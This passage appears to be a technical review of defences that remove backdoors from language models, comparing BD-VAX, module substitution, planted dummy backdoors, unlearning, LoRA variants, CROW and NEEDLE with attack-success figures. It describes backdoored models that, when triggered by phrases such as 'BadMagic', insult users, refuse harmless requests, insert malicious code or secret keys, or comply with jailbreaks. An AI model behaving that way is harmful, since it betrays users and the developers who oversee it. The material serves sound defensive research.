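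A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger, but Li and Kim reject this as too resource-intensive. In most of the methods below, the defender instead plants a new backdoor with a chosen trigger and behaviour, so every tool that needs a trigger works on it. This helps only if the attacker's backdoor depends on the same parts of the model, or if training against the new backdoor also weakens the attacker's.

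### Finding the channels with planted backdoors

Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, uses planted backdoors to choose which MLP channels to reset, because they found in earlier tests that the link between trigger and behaviour was spread across the MLPs.

1. Take 500 ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public training set. Make a poisoned version of each by inserting an invented trigger and substituting an invented bad answer. One pair is "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
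2. Train one copy of the suspect model on both versions, and another copy on the ordinary version alone.
3. Subtract the weights of the clean-trained copy from those of the poisoned copy.
4. Repeat with new instructions, a new trigger and a new behaviour until there are six sets of differences.
5. Score every MLP channel by the size of its changes and by how well they agree across the six sets.
6. Reset the highest-scoring channels in each layer. With full access, this means overwriting their weights with fresh random values. In the adapter-only setting, it means setting the matching rows or columns of the adapter's matrices to zero.
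7. Fine-tune on about 200 clean examples for five passes, to repair the damage.

In symbols, the subtraction for variant i is

Δᵢ = (θ_poisoned − θ_suspect) − (θ_clean − θ_suspect) = θ_poisoned − θ_clean

Subtraction cancels the suspect model's weights and most of the drift that any further training causes, so the method needs no clean reference model. It also cancels the attacker's backdoor, so the differences show only which channels contain the six new backdoors. BD-VAX assumes that the attacker's backdoor is in the same channels.

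The poisoned copy trains on 1,000 examples and the clean copy on 500, so unless both train for the same number of steps, the difference between them includes some drift from ordinary fine-tuning.

### The score

For channel j and N variants, the score is

s_j = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ over variants + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ)) over pairs of variants

Δᵢⱼ is the part of the difference that belongs to channel j, and ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ is its length. The cosine is 1 when two variants change the channel in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Negative values count as zero in the score. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

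Suppose a channel had only two weights and the defender made three variants. The numbers here are invented.

| Channel | Changes in the three variants | Average length | Average agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, 0.04), (0.04, 0.03), (0.03, 0.04) | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.0597 |
| B | (0.055, 0), (0, 0.055), (−0.055, 0) | 0.055 | 0 | 0.0550 |
| C | (0.003, 0.004) in all three | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0150 |

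B changes the most, but each planted backdoor changes it differently, which suggests that it responds to details of the particular trigger or answer. C changes the same way every time, but only slightly. A ranks first on the combined score. Agreement can add at most 0.01 to a score, so it affects the ranking only when channels have close average lengths.

### Removal scores

Li and Kim tested BD-VAX on models that, when triggered, insult the user (sentiment steering), refuse harmless requests, or insert a line of malicious code. The first five rows of the table are averages over five attacks, whose triggers are a single word, a phrase, or several of these in combination. The code rows cover one attack each. For the undefended 13B model, the refusal average is calculated from the individual results because the printed average (84.75%) doesn't match them.

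| Model and behaviour | ASR before | After, full access | After, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, sentiment | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, sentiment | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, sentiment | 57.8% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusal | 87.7% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, code | 67.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
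| CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, code | 76.3% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

These are the developers' own figures, and the sentiment averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because some of those backdoors barely worked before repair. On Llama-2-7B, three of the five started with an ASR below 14%. With full access, the other two fell from about 60% to 2.5% and 6.5%.

Refusal backdoors were harder to remove. In Llama-2-13B with full access, between 18.9% and 32.3% of triggered prompts still got a refusal, depending on the attack. Surprisingly, the defense worked better on the same model in the adapter-only setting, where the defender can do less. One possible reason is that zeroing part of an adapter falls back on the main model, which the attacker may never have changed, while using random values does not.

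### How much of the model it resets

With full access, BD-VAX reset 3% of the MLP channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. In the 7B model, that is about 10,600 channels containing 130 million weights, or 2% of the model's weights. In the 13B model, it is about 680 million weights, or 5%. In the adapter-only setting, BD-VAX left the main model unchanged but zeroed 35% and 40% of the adapter's MLP updates, which is hardly a targeted repair.

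Resetting a smaller share of channels might be enough. On one sentiment backdoor in Llama-2-7B, resetting 1% of channels lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 59.3% to 6.0%, and resetting 3% lowered it to 2.5%. Resetting 6% lowered it by only another half a percentage point. Fine-tuning on the same 200 examples without a reset left the ASR at 60%, so the reset was necessary.

Li and Kim note that the best share varies between models and tasks and needs tuning. But they judged it partly by attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without the trigger. The defender could instead plant one more backdoor, leave it out of the scoring, and choose the smallest share that removes it. This would only estimate the share needed to remove the attacker's backdoor.

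### Which parts of the design matter

Adding variants helped most with refusal. In the adapter-only setting on Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 40.9% with one variant and 10.7% with six. Improvement levelled off after five variants, and sooner for sentiment steering.

Li and Kim also ran the same refusal test with each half of the score alone. Ranking channels by size of change left 10.3%, slightly better than the 10.7% for the full score, while ranking them by agreement left 77.0%. The agreement term did not improve removal in this test, though it slightly reduced the loss of general capability. Since size alone worked so well, the benefit of extra variants probably comes mostly from averaging out channels that changed a lot in only one or two variants.

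The adapter-only tests include a comparison method that removes randomly chosen channels and then fine-tunes, which is close to the random control that many localisation studies lack. It left an ASR of 65.4% for refusal in the 7B model and 82.8% in the 13B model, against 10.8% and 12.9% for BD-VAX. In a test on Mistral that matched the number of channels and attention heads, random selection left 96.5% and BD-VAX 8.1%. Another table lists 57.7% for what seems to be the same random baseline, but the gap is large either way. These results are good evidence that the scores identify channels that matter.

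### The method still needs a guess about the behaviour

One of Li and Kim's tests contradicts their claim that BD-VAX needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. They scored channels using one type of planted sentiment backdoor, then used those scores to repair other models. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less on the four other sentiment attacks, but was still 84.3% on a refusal backdoor. When they planted backdoors suited to the refusal attack instead, its ASR after repair was 7.5%.

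The defender has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker chose, or cover several kinds, which means training more pairs of models and possibly resetting more channels. The form of the trigger may also matter. All the attacks used fixed words or phrases, so the results don't show whether the method works on triggers based on style or grammar.

### Fine-pruning and the logic of resetting

BD-VAX derives from fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018. As Li and Kim describe it, fine-pruning removes the neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover accuracy. The dormant neurons are pruned because they might activate only when a trigger is present.

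Fine-tuning on clean data hardly changes a neuron that responds only to the trigger. Pruning or resetting that neuron directly destroys the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour. The clean examples then only have to repair ordinary behaviour, which they are well suited to do.

Fine-pruning selects neurons that are inactive on ordinary text, so it misses backdoors that use active neurons and selects many neurons unrelated to any backdoor. With full access to Llama-2-7B, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10.9% for sentiment steering and 45.6% for refusal. BD-VAX keeps the same order of operations but selects by the planted-backdoor score instead of inactivity. It left an average ASR of 2.1% for sentiment steering and 6.7% for refusal.

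### Replacing modules from another model

A defender who has a second model, called a proxy, can replace selected modules of the backdoored model with the proxy's corresponding modules, without retraining. Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) call this Guided Module Substitution in *Cut the Deadwood Out*. They choose which modules to replace using a signal that weighs ordinary performance against the strength of the backdoor.

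A proxy is easier to find than a clean reference model, since Tong and colleagues report that the method works with different proxies, including untrustworthy ones. If the proxy has its own backdoor, copying only some of its modules may leave that backdoor incomplete. The proxy's modules must have the same shape as those of the backdoored model. Not knowing the trigger is still partly a problem, because the defender needs some way to estimate the unknown backdoor's strength, such as a sample of suspected poisoned data.

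Tong and colleagues tested text classifiers and generative models, and report that their method clearly outperformed the strongest rival defence, particularly against an attack that hides its trigger in word substitutions. Of the methods in this section, module substitution is the most strictly limited to the selected components, because no later training changes the others. But a module is much larger than a channel, and replacing one also discards anything useful it had learned.

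### Planting backdoors and then overwriting them

A defender can also plant their own backdoor by teaching the model a new trigger, then train the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the attacker's trigger stops working too. *Backdoor Collapse* calls its version of this method Locphylax.

It begins by planting two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both produce the harmless answer "What can I say". The training loss also pulls the two triggers together inside the model:

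L = L_plant + α · sum over both triggers of the average of (‖h − μ_own‖² + ‖h − μ_other‖²)

L_plant is the usual error on clean and triggered examples. Here, h is the model's internal state in the last layer for one triggered prompt, μ_own is the average state for prompts with the same trigger, and μ_other is the average for prompts with the other trigger. The factor α brings the two parts of the loss to a similar magnitude.

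After this step, the attacker's trigger often produces the planted answer too. In one example, the prompt asked for the sentiment of a film review and contained the attacker's trigger, "Current year 2024". The backdoored model answered "Aha, negative", where "Aha" was the attacker's addition. After planting, it answered "What can I say?" The defender then trains the model to answer normally on prompts with and without triggers. After this training, the model answered the example prompt with "Negative".

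For attacks of this kind, the average ASR fell from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama-3-8B, from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral-7B. The method also removed most of the effect of backdoors planted through human-feedback training or by editing weights directly, leaving an ASR of at most 8.25%. In another test, the attacks produced harmful text only after an opening refusal. The reported ASR was zero, but the test apparently used just 26 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

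A backdoor triggered by sentence structure was more resistant to the repair. Requests that opened with an adverb, such as "Maliciously, write a script…", still succeeded 23.1% of the time afterward.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler version to jailbreak backdoors, with one planted trigger and no term that pulls triggers together. The defender uses 200 examples to plant "BadMagic" as a trigger for harmful answers, then another 200 to train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. The method was tested on three models with three types of unknown trigger: a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence pattern. The attacker's ASR fell from 55–93% to 0–7%, so here the repair did carry over to triggers that looked nothing like the planted one.

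Training on refusals was much less effective without the planted trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.6% for the random string, 87.9% for the Shakespearean style and 24.2% for the sentence pattern. Extra safety training alone therefore doesn't explain the planted trigger's effect.

Iwahana and colleagues attribute this to shared internal mechanisms. They averaged the change that each trigger causes in a layer's activations and compared the averages by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. This is limited evidence for shared components, because two triggers that both lead to harmful answers will produce similar late activations even if they act through different components. The researchers acknowledge that similar outputs may explain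 part of the result.

Another possibility is that the attacker's backdoor was never very specific. Before anyone had planted "BadMagic" as a trigger, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already gave harmful answers to 33% of prompts containing it, compared with 5% of prompts without a trigger. A model that has partly learned to react to any odd string could learn to ignore such strings by training on just one of them. This doesn't explain the results for the Shakespearean-style backdoor, where "BadMagic" had only a small effect beforehand.

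### Does unlearning one backdoor weaken others?

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this kind of transfer with several backdoors in the same model. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families and eight backdoors. Two of the backdoors switch the language to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two change it to upper or lower case, and two produce the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

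To remove a backdoor, the researchers continued training the model on web text for 20 steps, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers didn't affect any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "BOB" left it almost unchanged. Almost nothing weakened a fixed-sentence backdoor except unlearning that backdoor itself. The 8-billion-weight Gaperon model acquired its two language backdoors during pretraining. Unlearning either one removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers planted much later. The effect of unlearning can therefore transfer between backdoors planted at different stages of training.

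To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and MLP. If d_a(c) is the average change in component c when they unlearn backdoor a, and d_b(c) is the same for backdoor b, the distance between the two removals is

distance = Σ |d_a(c) − d_b(c)|

with all changes measured on prompts that contain the trigger of b. Unlearning a usually suppressed b once this distance dropped below a threshold. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. This measure can't guide a repair when the trigger is unknown, because computing it requires the trigger of b and a successful removal of b.

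The fixed-sentence result suggests that unlearning an unrelated backdoor might not affect the one in the running example, where a nonsense phrase produces one fixed refusal. Planting and unlearning a backdoor with similar behaviour is more likely to remove it. Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors that put "You are stupid" before every answer by planting and unlearning another backdoor with the same effect, which left an ASR of 3% or less in Mistral-7B.

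All eight triggers were also sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though unlearning the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They chose a pair that already had weak transfer, so this test doesn't establish whether the models had learned to ignore the three-word pattern.

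### When transfer depends on the behaviour

Iwahana and colleagues found that planting and removing a sentiment backdoor did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. BD-VAX similarly failed to transfer between sentiment and refusal backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* seems to conflict with these findings, because its planted answer, "What can I say", has nothing in common with a jailbreak.

The recovery data may explain the difference. *Backdoor Collapse* appears to use clean examples from the same dataset as the attack, so a model with a jailbreak backdoor would be trained on harmful requests paired with refusals. Removing a sentiment backdoor involves harmless requests, which don't train the model to refuse. If this explanation is right, a defender could cover several behaviours by varying the prompts and answers in the recovery data, without planting a separate backdoor for each. Nobody has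 tested this directly.

### Which of these methods restrict the changes

| Method | What it changes first | Training afterwards | Restriction on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX (Li and Kim) | Resets or zeroes selected channels | All weights, or the whole adapter | Only during the reset |
| Guided Module Substitution (Tong and colleagues) | Replaces selected modules | None | Only the selected modules change |
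| Locphylax (*Backdoor Collapse*) | Plants two backdoors | Normal answers to triggered prompts | None described |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Plants one backdoor | Refusals to triggered prompts | Mostly LoRA, which limits rank but not location |
| Unlearning a known backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | Nothing | Original text after the known trigger | None described |

None of these methods fine-tunes only the selected components. A defender could combine them by using the BD-VAX scores to choose channels, freezing everything else, and training those channels so that the model answers normally when a planted trigger appears. The planted trigger would give the selected channels a useful gradient.

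Freezing the rest of the model could also keep the repair from reaching the attacker's backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that removal transferred more with a higher learning rate and a larger share of triggered examples, which suggests that larger changes to the model help. A small update might remove the planted backdoor but leave the attacker's intact. To check for this, the defender could plant another backdoor before the repair, never train against it, and measure its ASR afterwards.

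An attacker who expects this defence could also try to build a backdoor that works differently inside the model from the ones a defender is likely to plant. Iwahana and colleagues did not test such an attack. The attacker would have the harder task when the defender plants the new backdoor after receiving the model, because the attacker can't know which trigger and examples the defender will choose.

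## How full and low-rank fine-tuning compare

Searching for a backdoor's components is worthwhile only if training them works better than simpler repairs that need no search, such as full fine-tuning and LoRA. Studies differ on which of these two removes more of a backdoor, largely because they plant the backdoor in different weights and train on different data.

### Early results

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on ordinary text could remove a backdoor from the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. The backdoor made the model give the attacker's sentiment label to any film review that contained the trigger, a randomly chosen token.

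| Model | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Then trained on books | 6% | 87% |
| Then trained on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Then trained on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

Training on books or web pages brought both numbers close to where they had been before the attack, so it seems to have undone most of the attacker's fine-tuning, including the part that had improved accuracy. Training on Wikipedia articles removed the least of the backdoor and did the most damage. About 500 training steps were enough to remove the backdoor, however long the attacker had trained the model, compared with 400,000 steps for pretraining.

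This backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove. The attack penalised large changes to the weights, so there was less to undo. The trigger was also a single token from the model's vocabulary, and ordinary text may sometimes have contained it without the attacker's label.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reports a much less encouraging result, in which backdoors persisted through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Later studies have found everything from complete removal to no effect, sometimes within the same set of experiments.

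### Why a LoRA addition may be too weak

Luong and Chen consider a defender who freezes a poisoned model and trains a new LoRA adapter on clean data. The adapter could stop the backdoor by cancelling the poisoned part of the weights, but clean data doesn't show where that part is. The adapter could instead favour the correct answer so strongly that the trigger no longer determines the output.

They work out how strong the addition must be in a simple case, a linear classifier. This multiplies an input of length 1 by a weight matrix to get a score for each label. With Δ for the LoRA product BA, the repaired matrix is W + sΔ. The correct label is certain to beat the attacker's label on a triggered input if

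s > [ρ_b / (ρ_c − ρ_t)] · [σ(W) / σ(Δ)]

The terms are:

- s is the factor that scales the LoRA addition.
- σ(W) and σ(Δ) are the largest singular values of the two matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can lengthen an input.
- ρ_b is how strongly the poisoned weights favour the attacker's label over the correct one when the trigger is present. A value of 1 is the most that weights of this size could achieve.
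- ρ_c is how strongly the addition favours the correct label on the same input without the trigger, on the same scale.
- ρ_t is the most by which inserting the trigger can change the addition's preference. The result requires ρ_c to be larger than ρ_t.

The formula comes from adding up the two preferences. Apart from a constant factor, the correct label's lead on the triggered input is at least

−ρ_b · σ(W) + s · (ρ_c − ρ_t) · σ(Δ)

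In an invented example, σ(W) is 20, σ(Δ) is 0.5, ρ_b is 0.6, ρ_c is 0.5 and ρ_t is 0.2. The lead is −12 + 0.15s, which is positive when s exceeds 80. A common LoRA setting gives s = 2, which leaves the lead at −11.7, so the attacker's label still wins easily. If the trigger affected the addition more, with ρ_t at 0.4, the threshold would rise to 240.

Luong and Chen measured the singular values in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models often used for classification. In every layer, the largest singular value of the LoRA addition was far below that of the original weights. They also multiplied a trained LoRA addition in LLaMA by increasingly large factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum, then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts, but a factor of 128 also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

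They explain the weak additions by saying that the poisoned model can already do the task, so it has little to learn from clean training. One poisoned BERT model classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any repair. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a poisoned LLaMA model had plenty to learn and its ASR was still 100% after LoRA training. That training raised its accuracy on film reviews from 51%, about the same as guessing, to about 96%.

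The formula also covers only a single linear layer, whereas changing one layer of a language model alters the inputs of every later layer. The strength it gives is certain to be enough, but a weaker addition might also work. The proof mistakenly assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_b. The argument works only if the backdoor is no stronger than ρ_b, so the result holds only if ρ_b is the backdoor's exact strength.

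The formula does not depend on rank, which supports Luong and Chen's view that low rank is not LoRA's main weakness. However, removing a backdoor from a chat model could require a more complex change than removing one from a classifier, because the chat model has to produce a whole normal answer in place of the attacker's, rather than make one correct choice.

### Making the addition stronger

Luong and Chen's modified method, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways.

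1. During training, it randomly switches off about 10% of the original weights' contribution, so the addition has to learn more of the task itself.
2. It penalises overlap between the addition and the directions that the original weights already use, since some of those may carry the trigger's signal.
3. After training, it enlarges the addition until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights. It does this only in the top three layers.

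The table gives average ASRs, with ranges in brackets, over three models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA) and two triggers, the letters "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Every backdoor started with an ASR above 95%.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36% (9–78%) | 98% (87–100%) | 9% (2–17%) |
| Customer reviews | 55% (20–100%) | 96% (84–100%) | 5% (1–10%) |

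Full fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor than LoRA in all twelve of these cases, though often not enough to be useful. On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, both left an ASR of at least 98%. RoRA was also less reliable on this task, where the sentence trigger still worked on 60% of inputs in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

The comparison somewhat favours RoRA because Luong and Chen copied the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from an earlier paper, but reported the best of several runs for their own method. RoRA is also sensitive to how much of the original weights it switches off. In LLaMA, switching off 5% instead of 10% left an ASR of 54%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't see this difference, so they couldn't choose the right setting.

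The first change accounts for most of the drop in ASR. Alone, it lowered the ASR of the "mn" backdoor on film reviews from 100% to 10% in RoBERTa and to 23% in LLaMA. The overlap penalty alone left the ASR at 13% and 77%, respectively, and hardly affected the sentence trigger in either model.

### When training an adapter works better

In Li and Kim's tests, full fine-tuning did worse than low-rank training. As a baseline for BD-VAX, they fine-tuned backdoored chat models on 200 clean examples without resetting any channels. They did this once training every weight and once training only the LoRA adapter that contained the backdoor. The first five rows are averages over five attacks.

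| Model and behaviour | Before | Full fine-tuning | Training the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, sentiment | 28.2% | 29.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, sentiment | 57.8% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 69.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, code | 67.4% | 64.1% | 31.5% |
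| CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, code | 76.3% | 71.2% | 46.2% |

The printed averages for the repaired models in the first row are 29.96% and 10.62%, but averaging the five individual results gives the slightly lower figures above. By either set of figures, full fine-tuning barely weakened the Llama backdoors, while training the adapter removed between a fifth and two thirds of their effect.

One possible reason full fine-tuning failed is that its learning rate was too low to change the model much. Li and Kim used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for adapters, which are standard values for each. With an optimiser such as AdamW, a training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. If each batch held eight examples, five passes over the data would take 125 steps and could move a weight by only about 0.001. Li and Kim also report that plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of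 0.001 greatly reduced ASR, but they give no figures and don't report trying a higher rate for full fine-tuning.

The amount of data explains less. Luong and Chen trained for up to 20 passes on the tasks' own training sets, which contain thousands of examples, and LoRA still left most of the backdoor in place. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) used only 100 clean examples to fine-tune a similar set of Llama-2-7B-Chat models with sentiment backdoors, and the average ASR fell from 33.2% to 10.2%. Li and Kim reached the same final figure by training the adapter on twice as many examples. More data may still help full fine-tuning, since Kandpal and colleagues' 500 steps on ordinary text worked well, but none of these studies varied only the amount of data.

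A more important difference is which weights hold the backdoor. In Luong and Chen's work, the attacker poisoned the main model and the LoRA repair left those weights frozen, so the added weights could only counteract them. In Li and Kim's adapter tests, the backdoor was in the adapter, so training changed the poisoned weights directly. Both repairs are called LoRA, but they work differently, and the scaling threshold applies only to the first. A defender who knows that the main model is clean could even delete a poisoned adapter and lose only the other things the adapter had learned.

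This is only a partial explanation, because training the poisoned adapter still left more than half of the refusal backdoors' effect in place, and in Mistral it did only slightly better than full fine-tuning.

### Five repairs side by side

Kim and colleagues tested five repairs on the same twelve backdoored models in September 2026. They started with two small chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and planted six backdoors in separate copies of each. Depending on the backdoor, a triggered model insults the user, refuses the request, or inserts a secret key into code. The trigger is either the word "BadMagic" at a random position or a sentence such as "Current year: 2024" at the start.

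The repairs were:

- clean fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples;
- fine-tuning on the same 100 examples with the trigger inserted and the normal answers unchanged;
- CROW, a form of clean fine-tuning with an extra penalty;
- BD-VAX, which resets channels that it selects with planted backdoors;
- NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights with a formula.

Each cell gives the remaining ASR for "BadMagic" first and for the year second. All the backdoors started at 97.5% or higher.

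| Model and behaviour | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with trigger | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 22.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | 15% / 0.5% | 3% / 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal | 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 24.5% / 1.5% | 96.5% / 71.5% | 0% / 6.5% |
| Gemma, code | 98% / 95% | 84% / 91.5% | 2.5% / 0% | 29.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |
| **Gemma, average** | 69.3% | 29.4% | 5.0% | 37.6% | 1.7% |
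| Qwen, insult | 3.5% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 10.5% / 0.5% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 92% / 99.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 92.5% / 93.5% | 54.5% / 3% | 11.5% / 15.5% |
| Qwen, code | 98.5% / 99% | 85.5% / 90% | 95.5% / 87% | 74% / 33% | 0% / 0% |
| **Qwen, average** | 65.4% | 29.6% | 63.3% | 27.8% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE has the lowest average for both models, but the results differ widely between attacks. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the insult backdoors and almost none of the others. All the fine-tuning methods updated the poisoned adapter itself, so access to the poisoned weights was not enough on its own.

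Fine-tuning with the trigger left an ASR of 1% or less on all eight insult and refusal backdoors, compared with an average of 5% for NEEDLE. Fine-tuning's poor overall average comes entirely from the code backdoors, probably because of the training data. Those backdoors insert the key only when the trigger appears in a request for code, but the 100 training examples came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of general instructions. The model was therefore already answering most of them normally, and training had little to correct. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts for these attacks, so a fairer test would insert the trigger into coding prompts for both methods.

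BD-VAX did much worse on refusal than in Li and Kim's own adapter tests, where it left about 11% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model may explain the difference. The choice of planted behaviours could also explain it, because Li and Kim found that planted sentiment backdoors did not transfer well to refusal.

### CROW

CROW needs no knowledge of the trigger. Min and colleagues observed that in a backdoored model, a trigger makes the residual stream change more abruptly from one layer to the next. CROW trains the model on clean examples to keep these changes small.

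1. Compare the stream after each layer with the stream after the previous one. The consistency loss is the average of 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}) over layers and tokens, where h_l is the stream after layer l. The loss is zero if the direction never changes.
2. Change every number in the input embeddings by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction increases this loss. The disturbed input stands in for an unknown trigger.
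3. Run the disturbed input through the model and measure the consistency loss again.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary training loss plus α times the new consistency loss.

Min and colleagues trained a LoRA addition this way on 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes per model. Afterward, the average ASR was between 0.5% and 7% for sentiment and refusal backdoors in Llama-2 and Mistral. It's unclear how much of this comes from the consistency loss. They used a learning rate of 0.001, five times the usual rate for LoRA. When Li and Kim reran CROW at standard rates, the refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat still succeeded on 51% of triggered prompts. In Min and colleagues' tests on CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, plain fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a code backdoor from 63.4% to 3.1%, and CROW did only slightly better, lowering it to 0.9%.

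A high learning rate isn't enough either. Kim and colleagues kept the rate of 0.001, and CROW worked on Gemma but failed on Qwen's refusal and code backdoors. The two runs also used different numerical precision, because Gemma's training broke down in the format used for Qwen.

### NEEDLE

NEEDLE involves no training, but the defender has to supply the trigger and know where it goes in the prompt. Fine-tuning with the trigger is the fairest comparison because it is the only other method that uses the same information.

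The method starts by finding a backdoor direction in each layer. Kim and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the model's answers to 100 triggered prompts, did the same for untriggered versions, and took the difference. They then removed its component along the average for ordinary answers and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction b.

The simplest edit would stop the layer from writing anything along b. However, as noted earlier, this would also weaken genuine refusals. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, by comparing refused and answered harmful requests. It then changes each output matrix W, meaning the attention matrix O and the MLP matrix D, to

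W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u = b − RRᵀb is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. After this change, W′ writes nothing along b and exactly as much as before along each refusal direction.

As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction, (0, 1). Then u = (0.6, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.36. If one column of W is (2, 1), it writes 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along b. The edit subtracts (0.6, 0) × 2 / 0.36 = (3.33, 0), leaving (−1.33, 1). The edited column writes −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 along b, and its refusal component is still 1.

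The example also shows that protecting refusals requires a larger edit. Removing b directly would change the column by a length of 2, but the protected edit changes it by 3.33. The edit grows as b overlaps more with refusal. For Qwen's "BadMagic" refusal backdoor, the overlap averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the edit about twice as large as an unprotected one. Kim and colleagues attribute NEEDLE's weaker results on refusal to this overlap.

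They apply the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. Changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones, so they fit a small correction to D after each layer. This correction brings the refusal signals back towards their original values and writes nothing along b.

The edit's effect depended heavily on where the direction was measured. In Gemma, an unprotected version of the edit reduced the attack success rate of the "BadMagic" insult backdoor to 5.5% when the direction was averaged over the whole answer. The rate stayed at 100% when the direction came from only the last token of the prompt. This backdoor evidently continues to act while the model writes, so a repair based only on the end of the prompt can miss it.

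NEEDLE's edits have a lower rank than most LoRA repairs. The change to each O has rank 1, and the change to each D has rank at most 5, while the adapters in the fine-tuning tests had rank 8. This is good evidence for Luong and Chen's claim that low rank doesn't by itself prevent removal. A very small change can be enough if the defender knows which direction to change.

The method also worked on backdoors that the researchers had planted by full fine-tuning. It lowered the ASR of the "BadMagic" insult backdoor from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. The researchers didn't run the other four repairs on these models, so there are no results for repair by LoRA or full fine-tuning to compare.

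### Constraining the answers instead of the weights

Freezing most of the weights is an indirect way to protect ordinary behaviour. A defender can instead let more weights change and penalise changes to the model's answers. Gao and colleagues did this in *Patcher* (June 2026), with a LoRA repair of jailbreak backdoors. In general form, such a method minimises

repair loss + β · average difference between P′(· | x) and P(· | x)

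The repair loss measures how badly the model predicts the desired answers to triggered prompts. P and P′ are the answer probabilities before and after the repair, the average is over ordinary prompts x, and β weights the second term. This term adds the second half of the definition of removal to the training objective.

Freezing a component keeps its weights unchanged, but its output can still change. A penalty on changes to the model's answers directly measures the behaviour the defender wants to keep, but only on the sampled prompts. If the sample contains no mathematics, the repair could damage the model's mathematical ability without raising the penalty much. The penalty also requires answer probabilities from the unrepaired model, which takes extra memory or computing time.

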